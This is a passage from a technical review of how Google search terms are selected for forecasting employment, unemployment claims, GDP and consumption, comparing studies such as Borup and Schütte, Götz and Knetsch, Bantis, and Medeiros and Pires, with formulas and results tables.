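Koop and Onorante gave every term on an expanded list the same weight, whereas Borup and Schütte (2022), in *In Search of a Job*, used the data to select terms. They expanded the word "jobs" into 172 search series and forecast US employment growth over periods from one month to one year. Their best model had an out-of-sample R² of 29 to 62 per cent, well above that of models using a single search query or a large set of economic and financial indicators. An earlier draft, *In search of a job* (Borup and Schütte, 2019), details each step and reports an R² of 26 to 59 per cent with 173 series.

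### From "jobs" to 173 series

The draft starts from ten keywords, which also come from "jobs". Borup and Schütte entered that word into Google Keyword Planner, a tool that suggests search terms to website owners. It returned "jobs" itself and nine similar terms, such as "career", "part time jobs" and "job vacancies". For each of the ten, they added up to 25 related queries from Google Trends. They did one round of expansion, whereas Koop and Onorante had done two.

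The expansion gave 237 terms. The researchers dropped 57 with too few searches and another seven with no link to employment, such as "nose job". The expansion also found search terms that a forecaster might not have thought of, "indeed" and "craigslist jobs", which refer to popular websites for job adverts.

They then took the logarithm of each series and removed the average effect of each calendar month. Taking logarithms avoids the rescaling problem in Koop and Onorante's weights, because rescaling a series only adds a constant to its logarithm, and the seasonal adjustment removes that constant.

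Trends needed more care, because the series behave differently. A sequence of statistical tests decided the treatment:

- "Job fair" keeps returning to a fixed average, so it stayed as it was.
- "Career opportunities" moves around a straight line, which they subtracted.
- "Top jobs" moves around a curve, which they also subtracted.
- "Government jobs" has no stable level or trend, so they used its monthly changes.

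These results are for the full sample. For the forecasts, they repeated the tests each month using only the data available by then, so how they treated a series could change over time.

### Ten predictors at a time

If $y_t$ is employment growth in month $t$, the target is average growth over the next $h$ months:

$$y^{h}_{t+h} = \frac{1}{h}\sum_{j=1}^{h} y_{t+j}$$

The model first selects ten search series with the elastic net, a regression that combines the penalties of ridge and the lasso. It minimises

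$$\text{RSS} + \lambda\left[\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\sum_j \beta_j^2 + \alpha\sum_j |\beta_j|\right]$$

where RSS is the sum of squared errors. Borup and Schütte set $\alpha$ to 0.5, which gives the two penalties equal weight, and adjusted $\lambda$ so that exactly ten coefficients differed from zero. The lasso tends to pick one of several near-duplicates arbitrarily, and the ridge part reduces this tendency.

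They repeated the selection every month using only the latest 48 months of data, a short window for choosing among 173 candidates. By the earlier approximation for chance correlations, the best of 173 unrelated series would typically have a correlation of about 0.39 with a target over 48 independent months, and persistence would raise this. The selection was also unstable, since even the term chosen most often at each horizon entered only 40 to 56 per cent of the forecasts.

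The ten series then go into a random forest. A regression tree splits past months into groups, for example by whether searches for "job fair" were above a certain level, and forecasts the average growth of the group that the current month falls into. The random forest averages 400 such trees, each built from a random resample of the months. The splits let the forest pick up effects that appear only when searches are unusually high. But since each forecast is an average of past growth rates, the forest cannot predict a slump deeper than any in the 48-month window.

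### A weak benchmark at long horizons

The out-of-sample R² compares the model's squared errors with those of a simple average:

$$R^2_{\text{OoS}} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (y_t-\hat{y}_t)^2}{\sum_t (y_t-\bar{y}_t)^2}$$

Here $\hat{y}_t$ is the model's forecast and $\bar{y}_t$ is average employment growth over the same 48 months that the model uses. A value of zero means the model forecasts no better than this average. The published range of 29 to 62 per cent means the model's RMSE is 16 to 38 per cent below the benchmark's.

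The table shows the draft's results in per cent. The macroeconomic models use 128 economic, financial and sentiment series, and their row gives the best of three models at each horizon.

| Model | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search terms from "jobs", random forest | 26 | 49 | 52 | 57 | 59 |
| Search terms from "jobs", average of small linear regressions | 24 | 47 | 50 | 51 | 43 |
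| Best macroeconomic model | 22 | 44 | 45 | 18 | −10 |
| Search terms and macroeconomic series, random forest | 27 | 46 | 43 | 34 | 23 |
| Past employment growth only | 17 | 9 | −12 | −67 | −108 |
| Search terms from "employment", random forest | 24 | 45 | 53 | 56 | 56 |
| Search terms from "unemployment", random forest | 26 | 38 | 27 | 16 | 12 |

Up to six months ahead, the search model's RMSE was only 3 to 6 per cent below that of the best macroeconomic model. The difference was large at nine and twelve months, where the macroeconomic models did very badly.

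The macroeconomic models may have done badly because of how they combined the data. When Borup and Schütte tried each series alone in a simple regression, the best macroeconomic one had an average R² of 42 per cent across horizons, twice the 21 per cent of the macroeconomic random forest. Nobody could have known beforehand which series would do best, but the result suggests the indicators contained more information than the larger models extracted. Adding the indicators to the search terms also cut the twelve-month R² from 59 to 23 per cent, a bigger loss than a reliable selection step should allow when the pool grows.

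The benchmark was also easy to beat after the recession. At the end of 2011, its 48-month window still included the job losses of 2008 and 2009, so it predicted that employment would fall by roughly 0.1 per cent a month. Employment was actually growing by slightly more than 0.1 per cent a month. The search model gained most of its advantage during the recession and recovery, and gained more from 2012 to mid-2013. After that, most models did about as well as the simple average.

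The twelve-month result is statistically weaker than its size suggests (p = 0.076) because year-long growth rates overlap and the test contains few separate years. It also depends on the estimation window. The R² was 54 per cent with a 60-month window, 35 per cent with a 36-month window and 32 per cent with an expanding window.

### What the extra terms add

In the draft's simple regressions, the best single search term was "part time job", with an average R² of 40 per cent across horizons, compared with 49 per cent for the random forest. The second best, "job fair", reached 28 per cent. Only 52 of the 173 terms had a positive average R², so most forecast worse than the simple average. Borup and Schütte identified "part time job" as the best term only after the test, but using the random forest did not require knowing the best term in advance. This supports using many terms, especially since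 the obvious single choice would have been "jobs".

The elastic net seems to have contributed less than the longer list of search terms. Borup and Schütte found that the random forest did only slightly worse without the elastic net. They also found that leaving terms such as "nose job" in the list made little difference, since the elastic net usually removed them.

To check whether the method could produce such results by chance, the researchers replaced the selected terms with artificial series that had the same average, variance and persistence but no relation to employment. They repeated this 10,000 times, and the real search data beat the artificial series every time at every horizon.

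However, the median R² of the artificial series was 7 per cent at one month and 12 per cent at three months. Slow-moving noise can help a forest tell recent months from older ones, which may be enough to beat a four-year average. The artificial series also moved independently, while real search terms often jump together in a recession, so the test may understate how well false predictors can do.

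### Results for the states

Borup and Schütte repeated the expansion for all 50 states, combining each state's own search terms with those of its neighbours and the national list. The average R² was 22 per cent for forecasts one month ahead, 44 per cent at nine months and 34 per cent at twelve. At twelve months, R² exceeded 40 per cent in 20 states. The published study also found that search data predicted employment in individual industries.

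Forecasts were generally better for larger states, and weighting by population raised the one-month average to 31 per cent. Alaska, with only 30 usable terms of its own, was among the least predictable states. Small samples of searches are noisier, but employment in small states may also be harder to predict with any data. The state results make a purely national coincidence less likely, but they are far from 50 independent tests, because the same recession hit every state and all the models could use the national terms.

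### Changing the root

The draft and the published study both start from "jobs", so their similar results are weak evidence about how much the choice of root matters. The published version uses one fewer series, its sample runs to 2019 instead of 2018, and both ends of its R² range are three points higher.

The first draft, *In Search of a Job* (Schütte, 2018), differs more. It started from ten terms that Google Finance had used in its indices of jobs and unemployment, including "salary", "food stamps" and "unemployment office", and expanded them to 211. The R² was 65 to 88 per cent. But this draft kept thirty predictors instead of ten, used another method of seasonal adjustment, and combined the predictors with partial least squares, which builds a few weighted averages that move closely with the target. The benchmark models also had higher R² values than in the later draft, roughly 30 to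 60 per cent, so the choice of root term cannot explain the whole difference in R².

Selection mattered much more in that version. Without the elastic net, the R² of partial least squares fell to between 20 and 40 per cent.

In the best check, shown in the last two rows of the table, Borup and Schütte changed the root term and kept the rest of the method. Starting from "employment" made little difference, because nine of the ten keywords were the same. Starting from "unemployment" gave ten entirely different keywords and 120 final terms. The one-month forecast was just as good, but the twelve-month R² fell from 59 per cent to a statistically insignificant 12 per cent.

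The choice of root term still mattered after the expansion. Borup and Schütte suggest that people looking for work are more likely to search for "jobs" or "careers" than for "unemployment". The timing may also differ, because people look up benefits when they lose a job, while searches for part-time work or job fairs may reflect how hard it will be to find one. This would fit the earlier studies of the unemployment rate, in which D'Amuri and Marcucci found long-lasting gains with "jobs" and Tuhkuri found only short-lived ones with terms about benefits.

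### Future information in the list of terms

Like Koop and Onorante's list, this one can contain hindsight. Borup and Schütte re-estimated the model each month using only past data, but they used the same list throughout, based on searches over the whole sample. A forecaster in early 2008 would have seen a ranking based on four years of searches that didn't cover the recession or the recovery.

A list of search terms covering the whole period can favour useful terms. Suppose two phrases were equally common in 2007, but only one became popular when people lost their jobs in 2008. The list is more likely to include that one, so it partly reflects which searches responded to the recession that the model then has to forecast. "Indeed" may be another case. The website of that name opened only in November 2004, yet the term was among those selected most often for one-month forecasts.

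Google ranks the queries by popularity, not by their correlation with employment, so the leak is less direct than in correlation screening. The volume filter also limits the leak by requiring searches in at least 95 per cent of months, which excludes any phrase that nobody used until well after 2004. It cannot exclude an existing word that acquires a new meaning, as "indeed" did.

The draft reports no check for this problem, and the test with artificial series cannot detect it. Rebuilding the list at each forecast date, with the Google Trends date range ending on that date, would show directly how much of the gain remains.

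The same researchers did restrict the list in later work on weekly claims for unemployment benefits. *Now- and Backcasting Initial Claims with High-Dimensional Daily Internet Search-Volume Data* (Borup, Rapach and Schütte, 2021) used keywords and related queries based on data up to the end of 2014, and its forecasts began in January 2015. This is the closest they come to a reply, but it concerns a different target and doesn't show how much the earlier results would change.

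Yi and colleagues expanded "unemployment" into 25 search terms in January 2018, which allows an indirect comparison of nowcasts before and after the terms were chosen. Adding the terms cut the RMSE of same-week nowcasts of unemployment claims by 24 per cent from 2007 to 2016 and by 10 per cent from 2017 to 2019, a period mostly after the list was drawn up. Choosing the terms with hindsight may explain some of the difference, but the earlier period also includes the 2008 crisis, and search data tend to help most in recessions.

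### Weekly claims in the pandemic

Borup and Schütte's published sample ends before the pandemic, a shock that nobody had in mind when choosing the search terms. Their random forest could not have predicted the loss of more than 20 million jobs in April 2020, because the preceding 48 months contained nothing similar. The available tests of expanded lists during the pandemic instead use weekly unemployment benefit claims, which the US government publishes five days after the week ends.

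Yi and colleagues' list was already two years old by then. They estimated their lasso on the latest three years of data and set its penalty by cross-validation. The table shows the RMSE of same-week nowcasts in 2020, divided by the error from repeating the previous week's figure. Scott and Varian's BSTS model also uses search data, while TBATS uses only past claims.

| Weeks ending | Yi and colleagues | BSTS | TBATS | Error from repeating last week's claims |
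|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 March–4 April | 0.68 | 0.54 | 1.86 | 2,362,000 |
| 11–25 April | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 932,000 |
| 2–16 May | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.43 | 488,000 |
| 23 May–6 June | 0.54 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 232,000 |
| 13–27 June | 0.57 | 1.01 | 4.50 | 60,000 |
| 4–18 July | 0.63 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 105,000 |

In the first three weeks, both models with search data did much better than TBATS, although the typical error of Yi and colleagues' model was still about 1.6 million claims. That model had the lowest error in four of the six periods. Yi and colleagues give no pandemic results for the same model without searches, so it is unclear how much of its later advantage came from the search terms rather than from the way the model adapted.

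Borup and colleagues tested a longer list, expanding "unemployment" to 15 keywords and then to 270 terms, of which 103 had enough searches. Their model had a separate predictor for each term on each of the latest seven days, plus past claims, which made 722 predictors for 520 weeks of data. They estimated it with the lasso, the elastic net and neural networks, refitting every week.

The benchmark predicted claims from the latest published figure. Search data lowered the RMSE, on average across the methods, by about 25 per cent ten days before the official release and by about 55 per cent three days before it. With seasonally adjusted claims, the reductions were about 15 and 45 per cent.

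These averages cover January 2015 to August 2020, but a few weeks in spring 2020 dominate them. The benchmark's early nowcasts had an RMSE of 569,000, roughly twice the number of claims in an ordinary week before the pandemic. Borup and colleagues found no significant gain from search data when claims were at their pre-crisis average. The published version, *Mixed-frequency machine learning* (Borup, Rapach and Schütte, 2023), also strongly links the value of the search data to the pandemic.

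Their results also show that statistical selection can miss a useful term until after a shock has arrived. Before the crisis, past claims were the most important predictor, and the lasso gave search terms relatively little weight. Once the sample included the first jump in claims, the lasso selected many more terms, and "how to file for unemployment", which had been on the list since before the test began, became one of the most important.

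### Selection on the full sample in Europe

Caperna, Colagrossi and colleagues (2022), in *A babel of web-searches*, used expansion to find suitable terms in the languages of the EU's 27 member countries. They started from Google's topic "unemployment", took its top 25 queries in each country, and added up to ten related queries for each of those. The number of terms ranged from 15 in Cyprus to 382 in Germany. They used these terms to nowcast monthly unemployment rates up to the end of 2019.

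Caperna and colleagues found that neither the topic alone nor the full list improved much on a model using past unemployment, even with a lasso or random forest. Their nowcasts became significantly better in most countries only when they first discarded weak terms, using either another lasso or Boruta, an algorithm that keeps a predictor only if it is more useful to a random forest than randomly shuffled data.

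But they ran this extra selection on all the data, including the months they then nowcast. The ordinary lasso also selects variables, but it brought no comparable gain when it had only past data, so much of the improvement may come from future information. The selected terms support this suspicion, since both methods kept "eurovision 2013" in Sweden and a search for the meanings of names in Denmark.

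Caperna and colleagues combined the selected terms into a daily index and compared countries before and after pandemic lockdowns. The index rose and stayed high, whereas the rise in searches for the original topic faded after about four weeks. Official unemployment rates did not rise comparably, partly because governments paid firms to keep workers, but people's expectations of unemployment worsened. The index may have tracked fear of unemployment better than unemployment itself, but Caperna and colleagues did not test whether it could forecast either during the pandemic.

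Predicting the surge in US unemployment claims did not require an expanded list of terms. In *Using the Eye of the Storm to Predict the Wave of Covid-19*, Aaronson, Brave and colleagues (2020) used only the topic "unemployment". They estimated how claims and searches had moved together after hurricanes, which also cause sudden job losses, and applied that relationship to searches in each state. Their forecasts, made before the official releases, predicted much of the surge in the weeks ending 21 and 28 March 2020.

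## Studies that compare selection methods on the same target

Studies of Google search data report forecasting gains ranging from nothing to more than 50 per cent. These figures do not show which selection method picks the best terms, because the studies also differ in target, test period, benchmark and forecasting model.

A poor list of search terms for forecasting unemployment may do better than a good list for forecasting inflation, and a test that includes a recession usually favours search data. The model also matters, since preselection made much more difference to Borup and Schütte's partial least squares model than to their random forest.

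The choice of benchmark can change the result just as much. Bantis, Clements and Urquhart (2023), in *Forecasting GDP growth rates in the United States and Brazil*, used the lasso to choose economic indicators and search categories for nowcasts of US GDP. At the end of the quarter's first month, their error was 24 per cent lower than a simple autoregressive model's, but only 6 per cent lower than that of their own model without search data.

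A fair comparison changes the selection and keeps everything else the same. Few studies do this, and even they don't manage it completely.

### Ten selection methods for German GDP

Götz and Knetsch (2017), in *Google data in bridge equation models for German GDP*, ran ten selection methods through one model. Many central banks use bridge equation models like this one for short-term forecasts. It builds GDP from 15 components, and eight of these have a monthly indicator, such as industrial production for manufacturing. With only one lag, the equations for such a component are

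$$x_m = a + \rho x_{m-1} + \delta z_m + \gamma g_m + u_m$$

$$y_q = b + \phi y_{q-1} + \beta x_q + e_q$$

Here $x_m$ is the indicator in month $m$, $z_m$ is a business survey and $g_m$ is a search series. The first equation forecasts the indicator for months that the statistical office has not yet published. The second uses the quarterly average $x_q$ to forecast the component's growth $y_q$. The benchmark has no search data, so $\gamma = 0$.

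The search data came from a set that Google supplies to the European Central Bank. Götz and Knetsch dropped nine categories that they thought unsuitable, such as "Games" and "Pets & Animals", and a few erratic subcategories. This left 17 categories and 183 subcategories. They seasonally adjusted the series, took monthly changes and chose among them in these ways:

- They picked series by hand, once from the categories and once from the subcategories. For industrial production they chose two categories, "Autos & Vehicles" and "Business & Industrial", or five subcategories, including "Manufacturing" and "Classic Vehicles".
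- They uploaded each indicator to Google Correlate, deleted matches that looked spurious, and took the subcategories closest to the remaining queries.
- They used principal components, which combine many series into a few weighted averages, called factors, that capture as much of their variation as possible. This method ignores the target.
- They used partial least squares, which also builds factors but weights each series by its covariance with the target. They ran both factor methods on all eligible subcategories together and then on each category separately.
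- They used the lasso, and an adaptive version that penalises weak predictors more heavily, and allowed at most six nonzero coefficients.
- They used boosting, which repeatedly finds the series that best explains the remaining error and adds a tenth of its estimated effect. After 250 rounds, they kept the series that boosting had picked at least 50 times.

For each indicator, Götz and Knetsch first picked categories by hand, then applied the factor methods, the lasso and boosting only to subcategories within them. For industrial production, this left 41 candidates. The study therefore compares ways of refining an expert's list, and gives little idea of how the lasso would do with an unfiltered pool.

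### Search data alongside surveys or in place of them

Götz and Knetsch first added search data to all 15 components. The results were poor for several components without a monthly indicator, so they removed the search data from those. They then tested two versions of the revised model, one with search data alongside the surveys and one with search data replacing the surveys in the monthly equations.

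The table shows the model's RMSE divided by that of the benchmark, which always includes surveys. Each value is an average over twelve forecast dates, from 17 weeks before the end of the quarter to five weeks after it. The expanding window uses all past data, while the rolling window uses only the latest six years.

| Method | With surveys, 2013–16, expanding | With surveys, 2010–16, expanding | With surveys, 2013–16, rolling | In place of surveys, 2013–16, expanding | In place of surveys, 2010–16, expanding | In place of surveys, 2013–16, rolling |
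|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked categories | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.06 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 1.01 |
| Hand-picked subcategories | 1.03 | 1.07 | 1.14 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.12 |
| Google Correlate | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.09 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.02 |
| Principal components | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.08 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Principal components by category | 1.02 | 0.98 | 1.10 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 1.07 |
| Partial least squares | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
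| Partial least squares by category | 0.99 | 0.91 | 1.04 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Lasso and adaptive lasso | 1.02 | 0.98 | 1.02 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Boosting | 1.01 | 0.98 | 1.05 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.91 |

In every column, one of the two versions of partial least squares had the lowest average error and the hand-picked subcategories had the highest. With an expanding window, the hand-picked categories did about as well as the lasso or principal components. Average error therefore differed more between the two hand-picked lists than between the better list and most of the statistical methods.

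Some of the hand-picked subcategories were odd choices. "Classic Vehicles", for example, is on the lists for both industrial production and retail sales but has little to do with making or selling new cars. The Correlate list did better, although some of its entries look seasonal, such as "Toys" for retail sales and "Winter Sports" for energy production. Götz and Knetsch had uploaded the indicators without seasonal adjustment. They also used a single list throughout, so data from the test months may have influenced which terms were on it.

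The large gains appear only when search data replace the surveys, which is surprising because the forecasts improved after the model lost information. Seven weeks before the end of the quarter, all ten methods lowered the error, by between 17 and 46 per cent. Because such different selections all helped, the gains may come from something they have in common, such as the missing surveys. A model with neither surveys nor search data ($\delta = \gamma = 0$) would show how much of the gain came from dropping the surveys, but the study does not include one. Götz and Knetsch did apply the lasso to surveys and search data together, and it never selected a survey.

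The results also varied widely within the quarter, which the averages do not show. Partial least squares was tested with an expanding window and with search data in place of surveys. Seven weeks before the end of the quarter, its error was 46 per cent below the benchmark's, but one week before the end it was 25 per cent above.

With a rolling window, partial least squares did even better relative to the benchmark, reducing the error by 21 per cent on average and by up to 55 per cent. But the benchmark was also estimated on only six years of data. If this made it less accurate, the larger percentage reduction need not mean a smaller error.

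It is also doubtful that partial least squares was really better than hand-picked categories. With an expanding window and no surveys, its average error was only 4 per cent lower. The 2013–16 test covers at most 14 quarters. By Ashley's method, a difference at any one forecast date would have to reach about 10 per cent to be significant, even if the two sets of errors had a correlation of 0.98. The longer test includes the shorter one, so the two are only partly independent.

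Götz and Knetsch may also have used hindsight in setting up the statistical methods. They tried several cutoffs for boosting and several ways of setting the number of factors for partial least squares, and kept those that gave the best or most stable results. If they judged these results on the same quarters they used to compare the methods, the comparison favours methods with more settings to adjust.

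### Selection strategies for US and Brazilian GDP

Bantis and colleagues used a larger pool and did not filter it by hand. They had 115 economic indicators for the US and 96 for Brazil, plus Google's 25 main categories and 272 subcategories for each country. Their dynamic factor model summarises all the selected series in a few factors:

$$X_t = \Lambda f_t + \varepsilon_t, \qquad y_t = \beta_0 + \beta' f_t + e_t$$

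Here $X_t$ contains the monthly series, $f_t$ the factors and $\Lambda$ the weights that link the series to the factors. GDP growth $y_t$ depends only on the factors, converted to quarterly values. Removing a series from $X_t$ therefore affects the nowcast by changing the factors.

They compared five strategies. One kept every series. Three selected series using data from before the test, one with the lasso, one with the adaptive lasso and one with the elastic net. The fifth reran those three methods whenever enough new data arrived and used the one that had forecast best over the previous four quarters. The test covered 21 quarters, from the second quarter of 2014 to the second quarter of 2019, with seven forecast dates per quarter for the US and eight for Brazil.

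For each strategy, the next table shows the RMSE with search data divided by the RMSE without it, averaged over the forecast dates.

| Strategy | US, categories | US, categories and subcategories | Brazil, categories | Brazil, categories and subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every series | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.46 |
| Lasso | 0.96 | 1.04 | 0.91 | 1.22 |
| Adaptive lasso | 0.95 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.35 |
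| Elastic net | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.03 | 0.94 |
| Best recent performance | 0.93 | 1.09 | 1.04 | 1.15 |

Bantis and colleagues conclude that the gain from search data depends on the selection strategy. The same study is a chapter of Bantis's doctoral thesis, *Essays on Economic Forecasting with Alternative Datasets* (2024), but in the thesis abstract Bantis writes that similar benefits appeared in both countries "regardless of the variable-selection strategy".

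The forecast errors support the article. Adding the categories improved the nowcast at 13 of the 15 forecast dates with the lasso, but at only three with the elastic net. In Brazil, adding them lowered the error by 9 per cent with the lasso, the best result, and raised it by 4 per cent with the strategy based on recent performance, the worst. The benefits also differed between the two countries, because the strategy based on recent performance gave the largest gain in the US.

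The evidence is weaker for the US alone. Bantis and colleagues also report the errors with and without categories separately, and these imply that the elastic net gained about 3 per cent rather than nothing. The other US strategies gained between 3 and 7 per cent, so the differences between strategies may be negligible.

The results also do not establish that the lasso is better in general. The lasso and the elastic net are closely related and chose from the same series, so if switching between them can turn a gain into a loss, the selection is probably unstable. Most of the gains from adding categories were not statistically significant. However, Bantis and colleagues found broadly similar patterns in 2014–16 and 2017–19, including gains for Brazil with the lasso in both periods.

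For forecasts made in the quarter before the one predicted, using only the indicators and categories the lasso selected reduced the error by 35 per cent in Brazil and 10 per cent in the US, compared with using the full set. But for forecasts made after the quarter had ended, it increased the error by about 25 per cent in Brazil and 9 per cent in the US. More official figures were available by then, and the lasso may have discarded some that had become useful.

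The strategy based on recent performance also wasn't very selective about search series. For the US, it picked "News" every time and "Reference", "Science" and "Beauty & Fitness" more than 80 per cent of the time. It picked at least ten of the 25 categories that often.

### Why finer categories did not help

Adding the subcategories to the main categories usually raised the error. Bantis and colleagues suggest that the subcategories repeat information already in the main categories, but repetition alone would not explain why the error in Brazil rose by 46 per cent when the researchers kept every series.

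A likely reason is that the subcategories changed the factors. Adding the subcategories to the main categories raised search data's share of the Brazilian series from about a fifth to about three quarters. The factors summarise movements shared by many series, so a large block of search data can make them reflect swings in internet use that are unrelated to GDP.

The elastic net in Brazil is an exception. It did worse with the main categories alone but improved by 6 per cent on average when it could also choose subcategories. With both, it had the lowest error of all the Brazilian models for the last estimate before the official figure. Finer data can therefore contain useful information that most of the selection strategies failed to extract.

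Götz and Knetsch also found that their hand-picked list of broad categories beat their hand-picked list of subcategories. But their best results came from partial least squares factors built entirely from subcategories. Averaging many narrow series seems to work better than relying on a few of them.

### Three candidate lists for US consumption

Bantis also compared ways of building the candidate pool, this time for forecasts of US consumer spending. The starting point was a list of 22 keywords, such as "car", "clothing" and "hotel", chosen to match the headings in the official spending statistics. There were three datasets:

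- The related queries came from Google Trends. Bantis added the top five for each keyword, which gave 129 series, including "used car" and "hilton hotel".
- The second list came from Google Keyword Planner, the advertising tool that Borup and Schütte had used. For each keyword, Bantis took the five relevant suggestions with the highest search volume and downloaded their series from Google Trends.
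- The third list consisted of Google categories such as "Vehicle Shopping" and "Home Furnishings". Bantis chose these by judgement under the same spending headings, so they did not come from the keywords automatically.

Bantis fitted seven models, including the lasso and a random forest, to each dataset. The models forecast the annual growth of spending on durable goods, nondurable goods, services and all three together, from one to nine months ahead. The benchmark was a regression on past spending, share prices, interest rates, income and two indices of consumer confidence.

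Four targets and five horizons give 20 comparisons in each period. The table shows how often each dataset produced the lowest error across all models, and the average RMSE relative to the benchmark for two fixed models. The later period ends in March 2022.

| Dataset | Lowest error, 2017–19 | Lowest error, 2020–22 | Random forest, 2017–19 | Random forest, 2020–22 | Lasso, 2017–19 | Lasso, 2020–22 |
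|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related queries | 3 | 2 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Keyword Planner | 10 | 7 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Categories | 6 | 11 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

The counts for 2017–19 add up to 19 because related queries and Keyword Planner tied once. Over the two periods combined, Keyword Planner and categories each had the lowest error 17 times and related queries five times. Keyword Planner had the lowest error most often before the pandemic, and categories did afterwards.

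But these counts use the best of seven models, which a forecaster could identify only after seeing the results. With the random forest alone, categories did best in both periods. With the lasso alone, Keyword Planner was slightly ahead in the first period and categories in the second. The lists performed similarly enough that the choice of model could change their order, although related queries never came first in these averages.

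In forecasts of durable goods, the ranking of methods depended on the period. In 2017–19, the lasso with related queries had an error 37 per cent higher than the lasso with 128 economic series when forecasting nine months ahead. From 2020 onwards, its error was 40 per cent lower. The lasso with categories had a lower error than the lasso with economic series in both periods, by about a quarter in the first and a third in the second.

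The change may partly reflect hindsight about what people bought during lockdowns. Bantis used the same 22 keywords for the whole test, and they include "gaming pc" and "package delivery", which an economist picking 22 keywords for all consumer spending in 2016 might not have chosen. After the pandemic began, the lasso relied mainly on terms about computers and gaming to forecast durable goods.

### Direct comparisons

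The following table also includes comparisons from studies described earlier. Gains are reductions in RMSE relative to the alternative named.

| Study | Methods compared | Target | Winner | Size of gain | Did the ranking hold across periods? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Götz and Knetsch | Hand-picking, Correlate, factor methods, lasso, boosting | German GDP | Partial least squares | 4% over hand-picked categories, without surveys | Yes, but the two test periods overlap |
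| Bantis and colleagues | Five selection strategies | US and Brazilian GDP | Best recent performance in the US, lasso in Brazil | 7% and 9% from adding categories | Broadly similar patterns in 2014–16 and 2017–19 |
| Bantis and colleagues | Categories with and without subcategories | US and Brazilian GDP | Categories alone, except with the elastic net in Brazil | With the lasso, about 8% in the US and 25% in Brazil | Broadly similar patterns in 2014–16 and 2017–19 |
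| Bantis | Related queries, Keyword Planner, categories | US consumption | Categories with the random forest, no clear winner overall | 5% over related queries in 2017–19 and 4% in 2020–22, with the random forest | Yes with the random forest, no with the lasso |
| Niesert and colleagues | Hand-picked categories with and without Correlate queries | Unemployment, prices and confidence in five countries | No clear winner | Queries lowered the error in 11 of 26 comparisons | One test period |
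| Ferrara and Simoni | Preselection by t-test or none | Euro-area, German and US GDP | Preselection outside the recession | Often a third or more | No, the ranking reversed for the euro area in 2008–09 |
| Smith | "Redundancy" alone or a 21-term index | UK unemployment | Index in the monthly test, "redundancy" in early weekly nowcasts | About 3% for the index in the monthly test | Not compared by period |
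| Borup and Schütte | "Jobs" or "unemployment" as the root term | US employment growth | "Jobs" at long horizons | None at one month, about 32% at twelve months | Not compared by period |

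## How sampling error in Google Trends changes which terms are chosen

Downloading the same search data again can change a forecast by a few per cent, which is as large as many of the differences between selection methods. Google keeps drawing new samples of searches, so a forecaster who requests the same term, place and dates on two different days gets two different series. A selection method can therefore keep the term in one download and drop it in the next. In *The Proper Use of Google Trends in Forecasting Models*, Medeiros and Pires (2021) measured the differences between downloads and tested how they affect the lasso.

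### Two downloads of one series

Medeiros and Pires downloaded Google Trends data for "GDP Growth" three times, covering January 2009 to January 2019 each time. The correlations between the three downloads were only 0.52 to 0.66 in the US and 0.50 to 0.56 in Brazil.

Suppose each download is the sum of a true series $s$, which Google would report if it counted every search, and an independent sampling error $e$. The correlation between two downloads is then the share of the variance that is real:

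$$R = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

For "GDP Growth" in the US, the average correlation between downloads is 0.58, so sampling error makes up 42 per cent of the variance. A single download has a correlation of $\sqrt{0.58}$, or 0.76, with the true series. On average, its correlation with any economic target is 0.76 times that of the true series.

The remedy is to download the series several times and average. With $k$ independent samples, the variance of the error falls to $\sigma_e^2/k$ and the real share of the variance rises to

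$$R_k = \frac{kR}{1+(k-1)R}$$

Averaging seven downloads, the number Kohns and Bhattacharjee made, cuts the standard deviation of the sampling error by 62 per cent, because $1/\sqrt{7}$ is 0.38. Averaging 15, as economists have done to nowcast US business surveys and GDP, cuts it by 74 per cent. Medeiros and Pires compared two averages of seven downloads each and found a correlation of 0.95 for the US and 0.92 for Brazil, slightly higher than the formula gives.

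### How the selection changes

Suppose the true series for a term like "GDP Growth" has a correlation of 0.4 with the target over 120 months, and a forecaster keeps every term above 0.3. In a single download, the expected correlation is about 0.31, with a standard deviation of about 0.06 across downloads. The term passes roughly half the time, so two forecasters who download it on different days have about a 50 per cent chance of disagreeing on whether to keep it. If each forecaster averages seven downloads, the expected correlation rises to 0.38 and its standard deviation falls to 0.03, so the term almost always passes.

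Medeiros and Pires downloaded data on 20 economic search terms 14 times each for the US and Brazil. In each of 1,000 rounds, they built an artificial target from five of the terms plus random noise, then checked whether the lasso could identify the right terms. When they built the target from one download and gave the lasso another, it selected 51 to 63 per cent of the terms correctly for the US and 56 to 68 per cent for Brazil, depending on how they set the coefficients. When they used averages of seven downloads instead, the ranges rose to 65 to 74 per cent for the US and 68 to 76 per cent for Brazil.

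This probably overstates the gain for a real forecaster. The artificial target contained Google's sampling error, so averaging reduced the error in both the target and the predictors. Unemployment and GDP do not contain that error, so a real forecaster gains only from better predictors. For a term like "GDP Growth", averaging both the target and the predictor raises the correlation between them from 0.58 to 0.91, while averaging only the predictor raises its correlation with the true series from 0.76 to 0.95. Medeiros and Pires do not report how often the lasso's choice of a particular term changed between downloads, or how many irrelevant terms it kept.

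Their test with real data shows how much forecast errors vary between downloads. They nowcast daily cases and deaths from severe acute respiratory syndrome in Brazil in 2020, using searches such as "COVID symptoms". They fitted the same lasso to each of eight downloads of the search data and to their average.

| Target | RMSE, best single download | RMSE, typical single download | RMSE, worst single download | RMSE, average of eight downloads |
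|---|---|---|---|---|
| New cases | 901 | 1,058 | 1,341 | 889 |
| New deaths | 144 | 159 | 175 | 149 |

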